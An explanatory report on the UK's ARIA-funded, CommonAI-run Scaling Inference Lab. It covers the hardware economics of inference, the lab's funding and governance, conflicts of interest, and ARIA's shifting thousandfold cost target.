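# The UK's £50 million Scaling Inference Lab, run by CommonAI for ARIA

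## What was announced in February 2026, and what inference is

The Scaling Inference Lab is a British project that builds unproven AI hardware into working systems and compares them with systems already on sale. "Inference" means running a trained AI model to produce answers, as opposed to training it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put up the first £50 million, and a not-for-profit company, CommonAI CIC, runs the lab.

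CommonAI (2026) announced the arrangement on 26 February 2026. ARIA became a member of CommonAI and made an initial grant of £16 million out of the £50 million it had committed. CommonAI was to set up and run a research and engineering lab inside working data centres, while ARIA would lead and fund the programme.

ARIA is a public agency that funds ambitious research in the hope of scientific and technological breakthroughs. Parliament established it in January 2023, according to Sykes's Imperial College London news item, *New collaboration to transform the performance and sustainability of AI models*. CommonAI is an organisation whose members share computing infrastructure and the engineering that goes with it. The investment firm Anthemis and Cambridge AI Venture Partners launched it in September 2025. It consists of a community interest company (a British legal form for businesses that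 must serve a public benefit), which runs the lab, and a separate provider of computing services. ARIA joined five months after the launch, and the lab was the first engineering programme to start on the platform.

### One chatbot request, step by step

Suppose someone pastes a two-page letter into a chatbot and asks for a reply. Software first cuts the text into tokens, small pieces that are often parts of words. Two pages come to roughly a thousand tokens. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. If it has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, they take up 70 gigabytes. Before any request arrives, the operator loads the weights into the memory attached to an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU.

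The work then falls into two phases, and they strain the hardware in different ways.

In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a thousand tokens require about 140 trillion operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, can on paper perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. At that speed the arithmetic takes about 71 milliseconds. Fetching the weights from memory, which the chip needs to do only once for the whole prompt, takes 35 milliseconds if the memory delivers 2 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes longer, so computing speed limits the speed of prefill. Real chips fall well short of their paper speeds, so the arithmetic takes even longer in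 practice.

The model produces the first token of its answer at the end of prefill. The time to first token is how long the user waits for it, including any time in a queue.

The second phase is decode, in which the model writes the rest of the answer token by token. It cannot write them all at once, because each token depends on the ones before it. An accelerator has very little storage on the chip itself, far too little for 70 gigabytes, so for every new token it has to read the weights from memory all over again:

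70 billion weights × 1 byte ÷ 2 trillion bytes per second = 0.035 seconds

That is 35 milliseconds per token, or about 29 tokens a second for a single user, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about ten seconds. At the H100's rated speed, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip's calculating circuits are busy for only about one five-hundredth of the time. Doubling the memory's speed would nearly halve the user's wait, while doubling the circuits' speed would barely change it. The 2 terabytes a second is a round number, and newer chips read several times faster, but they also calculate several times faster, so the imbalance persists. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, which changes the figures but doesn't remove the problem.

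The standard remedy is batching. If 32 people are waiting for answers, the chip can read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for all 32. The extra arithmetic is nearly free, since the circuits were idle anyway. What does grow is a store of intermediate results (engineers call it the key-value cache) that the model keeps for each conversation so that it need not reprocess the whole text at every step. The chip must read each user's cache too. With an assumed 0.3 gigabytes per user, the sums for the same model and memory come out like this:

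| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 GB | 35 ms | 28 | 28 |
| 8 | 72.4 GB | 36 ms | 28 | 221 |
| 32 | 79.6 GB | 40 ms | 25 | 804 |

The last two columns show latency, which is how long one user waits, and throughput, which is how much the whole system produces. Anyone selling inference has to trade one against the other. Going from one user to 32 multiplies throughput by about 28 and slows each user by only about an eighth. The gains stop when the memory is full, which for an 80-gigabyte chip happens near the end of the table. Longer conversations need larger caches, so fewer users fit in each batch.

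A figure for tokens per second is therefore of little use on its own. A new chip might be excellent at prefill but ordinary at decode, or fast for one user but poor at serving many at once. A vendor who omits the batch size and prompt length leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

### From chip to cluster

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A hardware startup can therefore try to reduce the cost of decode by making the memory faster or by finding a way to use cheaper memory.

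Several accelerators, often eight, go into a server with an ordinary processor and network equipment. Servers go into a rack, a cabinet with shared power, cooling and networking. The International Energy Agency (IEA) compares a rack to a large refrigerator. According to figures in its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, one rack in an advanced data centre could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households by 2027. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027. Removing heat is now a large part of the design.

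"Cluster" usually means a group of servers or racks working together on one job. ARIA uses the word more narrowly, for each of the lab's numbered test systems, which it also calls "racks".

The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, servers and racks. It matters because the biggest models do not fit on one chip, and splitting even a smaller model can speed it up. If the 70-gigabyte model is spread over four chips, each has only 17.5 gigabytes to read, which takes just under 9 milliseconds instead of 35. But each chip then holds only partial results, which the chips must combine before the next step can begin. A model of this size typically has about 80 layers, and a common way of splitting it needs two exchanges per layer, or 160 per token. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the interconnect adds 1.6 milliseconds, bringing the total to a little over 10 milliseconds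 per token.

Now suppose a startup has memory that is twice as fast. The reading time halves, but the exchanges take as long as before, so the whole system becomes only about 1.7 times as fast. A slower network would shrink the gain further. This is why it makes sense to test whole racks. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (10 September 2026) lists what a new chip needs around it (memory to feed it, a network, software, power and cooling) and notes that an improvement in one component may disappear, or become much more valuable, when someone assesses the entire rack. A startup with a good chip can't find out which will happen unless it has a rack to put the chip in.

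### Does inference take most of the cost and energy?

CommonAI justified the lab partly by calling inference the phase "where most computing cost and energy use occurs". The release included no figure for this. For the companies with the best public numbers, the claim was false, or at best as likely to be false as true, in 2025.

OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024, $1 billion on computing for research and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Inference was under a third of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts inference at roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, with research and training making up the rest. For Anthropic, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for training in 2025, based on reports in The Information. A reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue implies another $2.7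 billion for inference, or about 40% of the two combined.

There are fair objections to using these figures against CommonAI. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so their figures do not establish inference's share of the global total. Much of the remaining computing belongs to firms that run models but seldom train large ones. Inference may well dominate there, though nobody seems to have measured it.

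"Training" also covers several kinds of work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Denain and Wu (2026) report that companies use most of their research computing on experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, before the run that produces a finished model. Generating synthetic data means running a trained model, so it is technically inference even though the accounts list it under research. If final training runs were a minority of OpenAI's research half in 2025, inference used more than twice as much computing as those runs did. One could therefore defend CommonAI's sentence as a comparison between the cost of making a particular model and the cost of using it.

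By the third quarter of 2026, inference must have become cheaper for Anthropic relative to what its customers pay, but the published figures do not show how its computing bill was divided between serving customers and research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue was $16.95 billion, most of it from customers paying for tokens, according to the company filing cited in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If inference had still cost 60 cents for each dollar of revenue, as the 2025 margin implied, it would have come to about $10.2 billion, more than the entire computing bill. Revenue grew about twelvefold over the year while computing and infrastructure spending grew nearly fivefold, which would fit a rising share for inference, higher margins, or both.

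The split between training and inference is harder still to estimate for energy. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and consumption at the AI-focused ones rose by 50% that year, but the IEA summary does not divide the total between training and inference. Some energy analysts hold that inference already uses much more than training. Accelerators draw power for both, so the split in computing time is a reasonable first guess at the split in energy, which again puts inference at about half or somewhat less for the big developers in 2025. Ordinary chat accounts for little of this. The IEA calculates that if every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, those queries would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. If inference does dominate AI's electricity use, the cause must be heavier work such as video generation,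 long chains of reasoning and agents that carry out tasks in many steps, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query.

The press release could more safely have said that inference accounts for about half of AI computing costs and that its share is probably rising. IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026), published the day after the announcement, contrasted the large upfront expense of training with inference costs, which grow with every additional user. The more cautious claim would have served the lab just as well, because computing costs run to tens of billions of dollars a year and cheaper hardware for half of that is worth having.

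### Two descriptions of the same lab

In its February release, CommonAI wrote of testing and improving AI systems under real conditions, and of supporting people who develop them for "finance, healthcare, science and national infrastructure". A reader could conclude that the lab would help British organisations run AI better, and that a hospital trust with a slow diagnostic model, for example, might apply.

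*The Scaling Inference Lab*, ARIA's page on the project, describes the lab more narrowly, as "a testbed for AI hardware technologies". Each rack incorporates one unproven technology, such as an accelerator, a type of memory or an interconnect, into a system on which real users can run models. ARIA calls such a rack a structured pilot, and builds it to compare the full system's performance with that of existing commercial products. The lab's customers are, in effect, startups and research groups with unproven hardware.

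The two accounts overlap. In the same February release, Suraj Bramhavar, the ARIA programme director behind the lab, spoke of giving startups a platform "to prove their hardware is ready for the real world", with the aim of cutting computing costs a thousandfold. CommonAI also said it was setting up a second programme, High Assurance, for regulated and mission-critical sectors. Banks and hospitals seem a better fit for that programme than for a lab for optical switches.

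Everything since February fits ARIA's description. An earlier version of ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab*, online by June 2026, already presented a hardware testbed and promised a new rack every six months. The September article repeated that schedule and described the first three clusters, which are for older GPUs, mixtures of accelerators, and optical switching. By late November, ARIA listed a fourth, for computing with light, and the government had added £20 million to expand the lab. The plan still includes real users, because a rack that nobody can run a model on proves very little, but their role is to test the hardware. Neither version of ARIA's page mentions finance or healthcare.

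## Who pays for the lab, who runs it and who answers for it

By December 2026 ARIA and the government had promised the lab at least £70 million in public money. ARIA had committed £50 million, starting with the £16 million grant to CommonAI, and the government had added at least £20 million. To create the lab, ARIA doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, the research programme the lab belongs to, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

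The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which sponsors ARIA, announced the government's share on 8 June in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The share was to be at least £20 million, and DSIT wanted the lab to take on more companies and build larger systems. ARIA now credits the money to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so responsibility within government appears to have moved since June.

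ARIA pays to install a technology partner's product in a rack and test it, and expects the partner to match this with money or technical work on the product itself. A startup short of cash can presumably contribute chips or engineers' time instead. ARIA's invitation to partners doesn't specify a matching ratio or a way to value engineers' time, so outsiders can't calculate the private contribution.

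### Where the money has gone

Every quarter ARIA publishes its payments and agreements above £25,000. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March and ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June make it possible to follow some of the money:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 28 January | ARIA pays CommonAI CIC | £6.3 million |
| 26 February | CommonAI announces ARIA's commitment | £50 million, of which £16 million first |
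| 12 March | ARIA signs a 24-month contract with Callosum (cluster 2) | £2.0 million |
| 10 and 22 April | ARIA pays CommonAI CIC | £4.8 million |
| 30 April | ARIA signs a 24-month contract with Oriole Networks (cluster 3) | £4.5 million |
| 8 June | DSIT promises money to expand the lab | at least £20 million |
| 24 June | ARIA signs a 12-month contract with Quettaflop AI (cluster 1) | £4.2 million |

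CommonAI received £11.1 million in the first half of the year. ARIA labels the payments "research project" and does not name the lab. If all the payments were part of the first grant, ARIA had paid about 70% of it by the end of April.

The first payment went out seven weeks before the public announcement. CommonAI is not among the agreements ARIA signed from 1 January onwards, so the two had probably signed by the end of 2025, when CommonAI was less than four months old. In the February release, CommonAI quoted Bramhavar, who praised its ability to turn research into "working, industrial-quality foundations". The release did not mention a competition for the award. ARIA's quarterly records state whether each award followed a competition, so the record for late 2025 should show whether this one did.

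The three partner contracts come to £10.7 million. It is unclear whether they count towards the £50 million, because ARIA files them under Scaling Compute, a heading that also covers research outside the lab. For example, on the day it signed with Callosum, ARIA signed a £3.5 million contract under the same heading with AI Sequrity, which is not a partner in any announced cluster. If the partner contracts come out of the lab's budget, ARIA had allocated about £26.7 million of it by the end of June, a little over half.

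ARIA's forecasts of these costs have been poor. In its first-quarter record, it expected to pay the cluster 3 partner £1 million over 15 months. A few weeks later it signed with Oriole for more than four times as much, over a longer period. ARIA warns that its forecasts may change. A larger job may explain the difference, but ARIA gives no reason in the record. It forecast £5 million for the cluster 4 partner.

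Neither the February release nor ARIA's description of the lab gives dates for the £34 million of ARIA's commitment beyond the first grant, or conditions that CommonAI must meet to receive it. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, wrote in the annual report that programme directors need the freedom to quickly expand what succeeds and to stop projects and redirect funding when things go wrong. It seems safest to read the £50 million as a sum that ARIA intends to spend but could still withhold in part.

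### ARIA's freedom and its limits

ARIA has unusually wide powers for a public funder. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, it may support research in Britain or abroad through grants, loans, investments in companies or prizes. It may attach conditions, including repayment and a duty to supply information. It may also give particular weight to work that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency until 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and would need the approval of both Houses of Parliament, but these safeguards do not protect its individual programmes.

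Ministers don't choose the projects either. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) leaves the choice of programmes to ARIA and the allocation of money to people with the relevant technical expertise. During ARIA's first funding settlement, a single business case covered the whole agency, and ARIA did not need DSIT or the Treasury to approve further ones. The agreement was due for review by January 2026. In June 2026 the government's web page for it, DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), still carried the April 2023 version, so it isn't clear whether the lab falls under the old terms or newer ones.

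Individual programme directors hold much of this discretion. ARIA usually appoints them for three years and can extend the term by two (*Term-limited by design*, 2026). A director defines and funds a programme, cuts what isn't working and puts more into what is. ARIA took the idea from DARPA, the American defence research agency, where ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to work. The argument for a fixed term is that a deadline makes people decisive. The drawback for a project like this one is that the person who conceived the lab will leave before most of its results are in.

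Parliament's main check is financial. Each year ARIA must send its accounts to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the head of the National Audit Office, who examines and certifies them. The Secretary of State must then lay the certified accounts before Parliament with an annual report. This audit establishes that ARIA spent the money properly, but not that a rack was worth building. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee can pursue that question by summoning the chief executive, who is personally responsible for value for money. ARIA's tolerance of failure makes the questioning harder, because a rack that loses to Nvidia's may still be a good use of its money. The committee could reasonably demand that ARIA know why the rack lost. Fisher herself wrote in the annual report that a well-understood failure is often the quickest route to progress.

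Members of the public have less access to information, because ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to ask public bodies for documents. Ministers had argued that requests would burden a small agency. ARIA had 86 staff at the end of March 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, ruled in *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022) that the department then responsible for ARIA had been wrong to withhold the information behind the government's position, and ordered the department to disclose it.

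ARIA points out that people can still ask DSIT for any information it holds about ARIA, but the framework agreement does not expect ARIA to give DSIT information to satisfy such a request. The Act does not cover CommonAI either, because it is a private company. A contributor to Wonkhe, a website on higher education policy, called ARIA's transparency "tightly controlled" and thought more transparency was generally better, even if it somewhat reduced efficiency.

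ARIA does have to obey the Environmental Information Regulations, which give a separate right to environmental information. These could matter to the lab because they cover energy, and a rack's electricity use is one of the main things a buyer would want to know. However, I would not count on an easy answer.

 

In April 2025 Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) accused the agency of wrongly claiming that some information was not "environmental information". Hansard's *ARIA* (2025) records a reply, given in the House of Lords that July, that ARIA complies fully with the regulations, publishes its responses to all such requests and discloses its spending every quarter.

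### CommonAI's two companies

Sir Andy Hopper chairs CommonAI CIC, the community interest company that spends the money, and Gavin Ferris is its chief executive. Both also belong to the four-person team at Cambridge AI Venture Partners, which launched CommonAI with Anthemis. The other two members are Rob Mullins and Mike Halsall.

CommonAI CIC works as an engineering club. Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that helped design the structure, says in *CommonAI* (2026) that startups, larger companies, academics and investors join as members and take part in the programmes that suit them. By June 2026 there were two programmes, High Assurance and the Scaling Inference Lab. ARIA leads the Scaling Inference Lab as a member of the club. The other company, CommonAI Compute Ltd, gives members access to GPUs at what the founders call affordable prices.

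British law requires a community interest company to keep its assets for the benefit of the community it serves, a rule known as the asset lock. The company may sell assets at full market value, or pass them to a charity or another community interest company, but it may not give them to its owners. If it has private shareholders, their dividends cannot exceed 35% of the profits available for distribution. If it has no shares, it pays no dividends. It must also report publicly each year on how it has served its community, and a state regulator can intervene if it fails to meet its obligations. CommonAI CIC therefore cannot give Anthemis any equipment that it itself buys with ARIA's grant.

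The asset lock does not prevent CommonAI CIC from buying computing time from CommonAI Compute, because a community interest company can pay ordinary commercial prices for goods and services, including to businesses connected with its founders. CommonAI Compute is not a community interest company, as its name shows, so the lock does not cover its profits. Neither Mishcon de Reya's account nor the launch announcement identifies its owners.

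Barclays has since invested in CommonAI and joined the High Assurance programme, according to Retail Banker International's *Barclays invests in CommonAI*. Tech.eu (2026), a database of funding rounds, dates the deal to 9 June 2026 and gives no amount. Neither source identifies which CommonAI company took the investment. An investor in the compute company could expect an ordinary commercial return, while one in the community interest company would face the cap.

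### How far the OpenTitan precedent carries over

ARIA and CommonAI's lawyers, Mishcon de Reya, both cite lowRISC, an earlier Cambridge project, as evidence that this model works. lowRISC is a community interest company that brings firms together to develop open-source chip designs, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Its best-known project, OpenTitan, is a "root of trust", a security chip that checks that nobody has tampered with the first software a computer runs when it starts up. Mishcon de Reya calls it the first commercial chip developed as open source and reports that it now ships in Chromebook laptops. Members of Cambridge AI Venture Partners worked on OpenTitan.

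That achievement is relevant to the lab because people now at CommonAI have helped get competing companies to share engineering work and agree on who may use the result. They have also seen a design through to a product that a very large customer was willing to ship, which is further than most research projects get.

But OpenTitan was a different sort of job, because its members worked on a single design that all of them could use. Few laptop makers compete on security chips, so it made sense to share one. Each partner in the lab, by contrast, brings technology that it owns and hopes to sell, often in competition with the other partners. CommonAI has to build that technology into a rack and test whether it beats the products on sale. Nothing about OpenTitan shows that the team can act as a neutral tester or run racks in a commercial data centre. The lab has also promised a new rack every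 six months, whereas OpenTitan, which Google and lowRISC announced in 2019, took years to get into laptops.

### Investors, selection and ownership

Bramhavar promised startups a "rigorous, independent platform". CommonAI is independent of Nvidia and the other big suppliers, which is probably what startups care about most. Its independence from investors is harder to judge. When it launched the platform, Anthemis (2025) planned to raise a series of CommonAI-branded venture funds, whose companies would get capital and access to the platform. Anthemis's founder and chief executive, Amy Nauiokas, is a director of CommonAI, according to Retail Banker International, which does not specify which CommonAI company.

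Suppose one of these funds bought a stake in a startup making optical chips. A place in the lab would give the startup public money for testing and, if the test went well, evidence to show customers. A rival applying for the same place could fairly ask who was making the decision. However, the announcements about the four current partners disclose no stake held by Anthemis or Cambridge AI Venture Partners, and the first planned fund is for companies applying AI in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare, rather than developing new chips.

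Ferris said at the launch that CommonAI CIC is "unconflicted" and that its legal form protects its members' interests. He is partly right, because the asset lock stops the founders from taking the company's property, and its directors, like those of any British company, have a legal duty to avoid conflicts of interest or have them authorised. But applicants can't tell from these rules whether a director with a financial interest would step aside when the lab chose between two startups. A public register of interests and a written recusal rule would deal with the problem cheaply.

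The question is pressing because CommonAI will run the selection of future partners. ARIA provides a check, as it holds the contracts with Callosum, Oriole and Quettaflop itself. It awarded Callosum's directly and the other two after what it calls a market assessment. But CommonAI will help pick a technology, will build the rack around it and will then help report how well it performed. A run of failures would make its choices look bad shortly before it needed more money. That would tempt it to choose safe technologies or describe poor results kindly, even if no investor had a stake in anything the lab tested.

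The framework agreement requires ARIA's chair to ensure that the agency has a robust policy on conflicts of interest, but this duty does not extend to CommonAI's policy. ARIA quotes Nick McKeown among the lab's outside supporters and identifies him by his posts at Stanford and Oxford. He has also sat on ARIA's board since April 2025, and the annual report describes him as a senior fellow at Intel, which makes AI chips. It is not improper for a board member to praise the agency's project, but clear labelling would help readers see that his support is not independent.

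The founders have described a general arrangement for intellectual property. Members develop technology together, may license it commercially within their own products, and get access to a shared store of designs, software and data. CommonAI releases some of the work as open source after a delay. Neither Anthemis nor Mishcon de Reya says how long the delay is or how CommonAI decides what to release.

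The arrangement makes sense for software that several members write together, but less so for a rack built around one company's secret chip. A startup will want to keep its design, and few would apply if they had to give it up. Companies have a weaker claim to the measurements, because the public is paying for them and their value depends on people seeing the bad ones. Neither the February release nor ARIA's description of the lab specifies who owns the results, or whether a partner can block publication of a disappointing one. ARIA could settle this in its contracts, since the Act allows it to require information as a condition of funding.

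### A new director, and money after the grant

Bramhavar is approaching the end of his term. ARIA plans to split his work between a lab director and a new programme director who will develop further programmes in the same field. It was advertising for the lab director in September 2026, and applications were still open in late November.

ARIA has managed a similar handover before. David "davidad" Dalrymple left its Safeguarded AI programme after almost three years, and Nora Ammann took over. She had helped to shape it from the start as its science and technology lead. But the lab may have to hire its new director from outside, while three or four racks are at various stages. In its short description of the post, ARIA does not explain how the new director will share authority with Ferris at CommonAI.

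According to the description, the director will set the lab's operating model, long-term funding and governance. ARIA therefore committed £50 million before settling how the lab would support itself or who would ultimately control it. This is defensible for an agency designed to move fast, and it would be hard to recruit a director who had no say in these matters. But it leaves most of the questions about conflicts and ownership to someone ARIA had not yet appointed.

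Once the grant runs out, the lab could draw on several sources of income, each with a drawback. Charging the startups it tests would make it dependent on the companies it is supposed to judge. Large buyers of AI hardware might pay for reliable comparisons, but they would probably want to see the results first. More public money would keep the results open, but only for as long as ministers stayed interested. ARIA says only that it wants the new director to put the lab on a path to "scale and sustainability". A decision will be needed roughly when the existing contracts end, which is June 2027 for Quettaflop and the spring of 2028 for Callosum and Oriole.

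## The target of cutting AI computing costs a thousandfold

ARIA's Scaling Compute programme aims to make AI hardware more than a thousand times cheaper. That number has stayed the same since Bramhavar proposed it in 2023, but ARIA has changed its description of which cost should fall.

### From a thesis to twelve projects

Bramhavar (2023), in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, argued that digital computing had stopped getting steadily cheaper and that there were other ways to compute, found in nature. His simplest example is addition. A digital chip adds two numbers using logic gates, each made of several transistors, whereas joining two wires adds their currents without any gates.

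Circuits can multiply in a similar way. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. Suppose two of a model's weights are 3 and 4, stored as the conductances of two resistors, and the inputs are voltages of 0.2 and 0.1. The currents are 0.6 and 0.4, and they add up to 1.0 where the wires meet, which is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1. Running an AI model consists largely of sums like this. Because the weights stay in the circuit that does the arithmetic, the chip avoids the constant reading from memory that slows decode. The drawback is that electrical noise and small differences between resistors make the result less precise. Bramhavar cited projections that such methods could be over a thousand times more efficient, but these were for single operations, not whole machines.

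ARIA opened the programme to applicants in March 2024 with £42 million, according to The Next Web's *UK looks to nature to train AI at 0.1% of the cost* (2024). It had a second aim besides the thousandfold: to get there without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories. In October 2024, ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) introduced the twelve projects, which by then shared nearly £50 million:

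| Kind of project | Recipient | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Imec | Combining existing simulators with data on the cost of advanced chipmaking |
| Simulation | Imperial, Edinburgh and Cambridge | Modelling how a large AI model would run on a given design |
| Networking | Alphawave Semi | Circuits that link electronic chips to optical connections |
| Networking | Oxford | New network designs for AI systems |
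| New ways to calculate | Cornell | Training methods for low-precision analogue chips |
| New ways to calculate | Fractile | Analogue multiplication inside memory |
| New ways to calculate | King's College London | Brain-inspired circuits and training methods |
| New ways to calculate | KU Leuven | Circuits that solve problems by settling into a low-energy state |
| New ways to calculate | Normal Computing UK | Matrix inversion with linked oscillators |
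| New ways to calculate | Rain AI UK (first project) | Scaling up training methods based on minimising energy |
| New ways to calculate | Rain AI UK (second project) | Networks of resistors that minimise energy |
| New ways to calculate | Signaloid | Matrix inversion on a chip that handles probabilities |

Fractile received £5 million, according to Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024). Sykes reports £4.5 million over three years for the project at Imperial, Edinburgh and Cambridge.

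None of the lab's four partners was among the original recipients, and its cluster 4 covers optical computing, for which ARIA turned down proposals in 2024. But some people are connected to both the lab and the earlier projects. One leader of the simulation project is Robert Mullins of Cambridge, apparently the Rob Mullins whose firm helped launch CommonAI. If so, ARIA was funding one of the people behind CommonAI more than a year before it paid CommonAI anything. Nick McKeown, who endorsed the lab and now sits on ARIA's board, is on the Oxford team.

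### From training models to running them

The target originally applied to training. Bramhavar reasoned that most research on AI hardware already focused on inference, whereas the ability to train models determined what AI could do. The University of Oxford's *New, ARIA-backed project aims to unlock radically cheaper AI hardware*, published in November 2024, gave the same target. Oxford's project aimed to fit everything needed to train a leading model, including hundreds of accelerators, on a single computer card.

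Three months later, Bramhavar (2025) wrote in *Moving Targets in AI* that OpenAI's new reasoning models, which get better answers by doing more inference, had made ever larger training runs less important. He conceded that the programme had not predicted this. He also asked the twelve teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical one, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, because a chip's specifications leave out too much of what determines whether anyone will use it.

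The next day ARIA advertised for a team to track the cost of training, fine-tuning and inference on commercial hardware, although its stated target was still a thousandfold cut in the hardware cost of training. By September 2026, ARIA was describing its 2024 target as a thousandfold cut in the cost of "running large-scale AI", but the original target was for training. Its page of closed funding calls still gave the training target in August, and its main programme page now refers only to "the cost of AI hardware", which could mean the cost of training AI or of running it.

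ARIA had good reasons to change the target. A lab that tests inference needs a target for inference, and models that reason for longer have made inference a larger share of computing costs. But ARIA should have announced a new target instead of rewording the old one. A chip that makes training cheaper may do little for inference, so readers need to know whether ARIA will judge success by the cost of training or of inference.

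### A thousand times cheaper than what?

ARIA did set a starting point for the training target in its 2024 call. It took three tasks from MLPerf, a set of standard industry tests, and plotted how long each took against what the hardware cost. The target was to do the same work in the same time for a thousandth of the cost. In ARIA's worked example, 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs finished a GPT training task in 58.3 minutes, at a total cost of £4.4 million.

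The £4.4 million must be mostly the cost of owning the machine, because renting 512 H100s for 58 minutes would cost only about $1,200 at the March 2026 rate in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The target therefore amounts to a machine costing about £4,400 that does the same job in the same time.

Even as the cost of a machine, £4.4 million looks low. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000, and at that price the GPUs alone would cost about $15 million. ARIA warned that it had left out network switches, optical cables and cooling, but that doesn't explain a low figure for the GPUs. ARIA may have used the GPUs' manufacturing cost instead of Nvidia's price, since it asked the research teams to estimate manufacturing costs for their own designs. That would be fair if both sides of the comparison used manufacturing cost, but comparing a startup's manufacturing cost with Nvidia's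 selling price would credit the new technology with savings that come from Nvidia's profit margin.

Neither ARIA's September article nor its page on the lab gives a baseline for inference. A usable baseline would specify a model, a response time and the best commercial system on a given date. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes an ARIA-funded benchmark of inference costs, released in September, that could supply one.

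### What a million tokens cost

The natural unit for an inference target is the cost of a million tokens. The formula is short:

Cost per million tokens = (purchase price ÷ hours of life + power × electricity price + operation) ÷ millions of tokens per hour

An illustrative rack costs £600,000 and lasts four years, or 35,040 hours, so the purchase price comes to £17.12 an hour. The rack draws 40 kilowatts, and electricity at £0.20 per kilowatt-hour adds £8 an hour. The total is about £25 an hour, excluding staff, space and repairs. At 20,000 tokens a second, the rack produces 72 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about £0.35.

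The table shows what various improvements would do:

| Change to the illustrative rack | Cost per hour | Cost per million tokens | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £25.12 | £0.35 | 1 |
| Power cut by 90% | £17.92 | £0.25 | 1.4 |
| Purchase price halved | £16.56 | £0.23 | 1.5 |
| Speed doubled | £25.12 | £0.17 | 2 |
| All three | £9.36 | £0.065 | 5.4 |

Lumai advertises a 90% reduction in power use for its optical technology. That would make tokens only 1.4 times cheaper here, because most of the cost is buying the rack. Even free electricity would make them only about 1.5 times cheaper. The effect would be smaller if realistic operating costs were added, and larger if electricity were more expensive or the rack were cheaper.

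The rack must also be kept busy to reach these figures. However good its chips are, a rack that is idle half the time costs at least two-thirds more per token.

A thousandfold cut is far beyond anything in the table. At the same speed, the rack would have to cost 2.5 pence an hour. If half of that went on hardware and half on electricity, the rack would cost about £440 to buy and draw about 63 watts. At its current cost, the rack would have to produce 20 million tokens a second. Any realistic route would combine a much lower hourly cost with a much higher speed, and no single component is likely to achieve both.

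### The price of AI is falling anyway

Commercial systems will keep improving while the lab builds its racks, and the prices of AI services are falling fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, to account for models that were cheap per token but used many tokens. They then tried to separate the causes using open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. After dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware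 prices, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Hardware and tighter profit margins each contributed less.

These figures are all prices, which customers pay, rather than costs, which the operator pays to produce the tokens. In 2026, token prices fell while the cost of renting GPUs rose. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the price businesses paid per token fell 41% between March and September. But the rent for an Nvidia H100 GPU on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that average token prices fell another 39% that month, while rents for three kinds of Nvidia GPU rose by between 4% and 11%.

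Smaller models, better software and thinner margins can all lower the price of tokens even as hardware becomes more expensive. Customers also lower the average token price when they switch to cheaper models. Rents are a poor guide to efficiency too, because the H100 cost nearly 40% more to rent in March even though the chip hadn't changed. Rents can also reverse direction quickly. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of supply.

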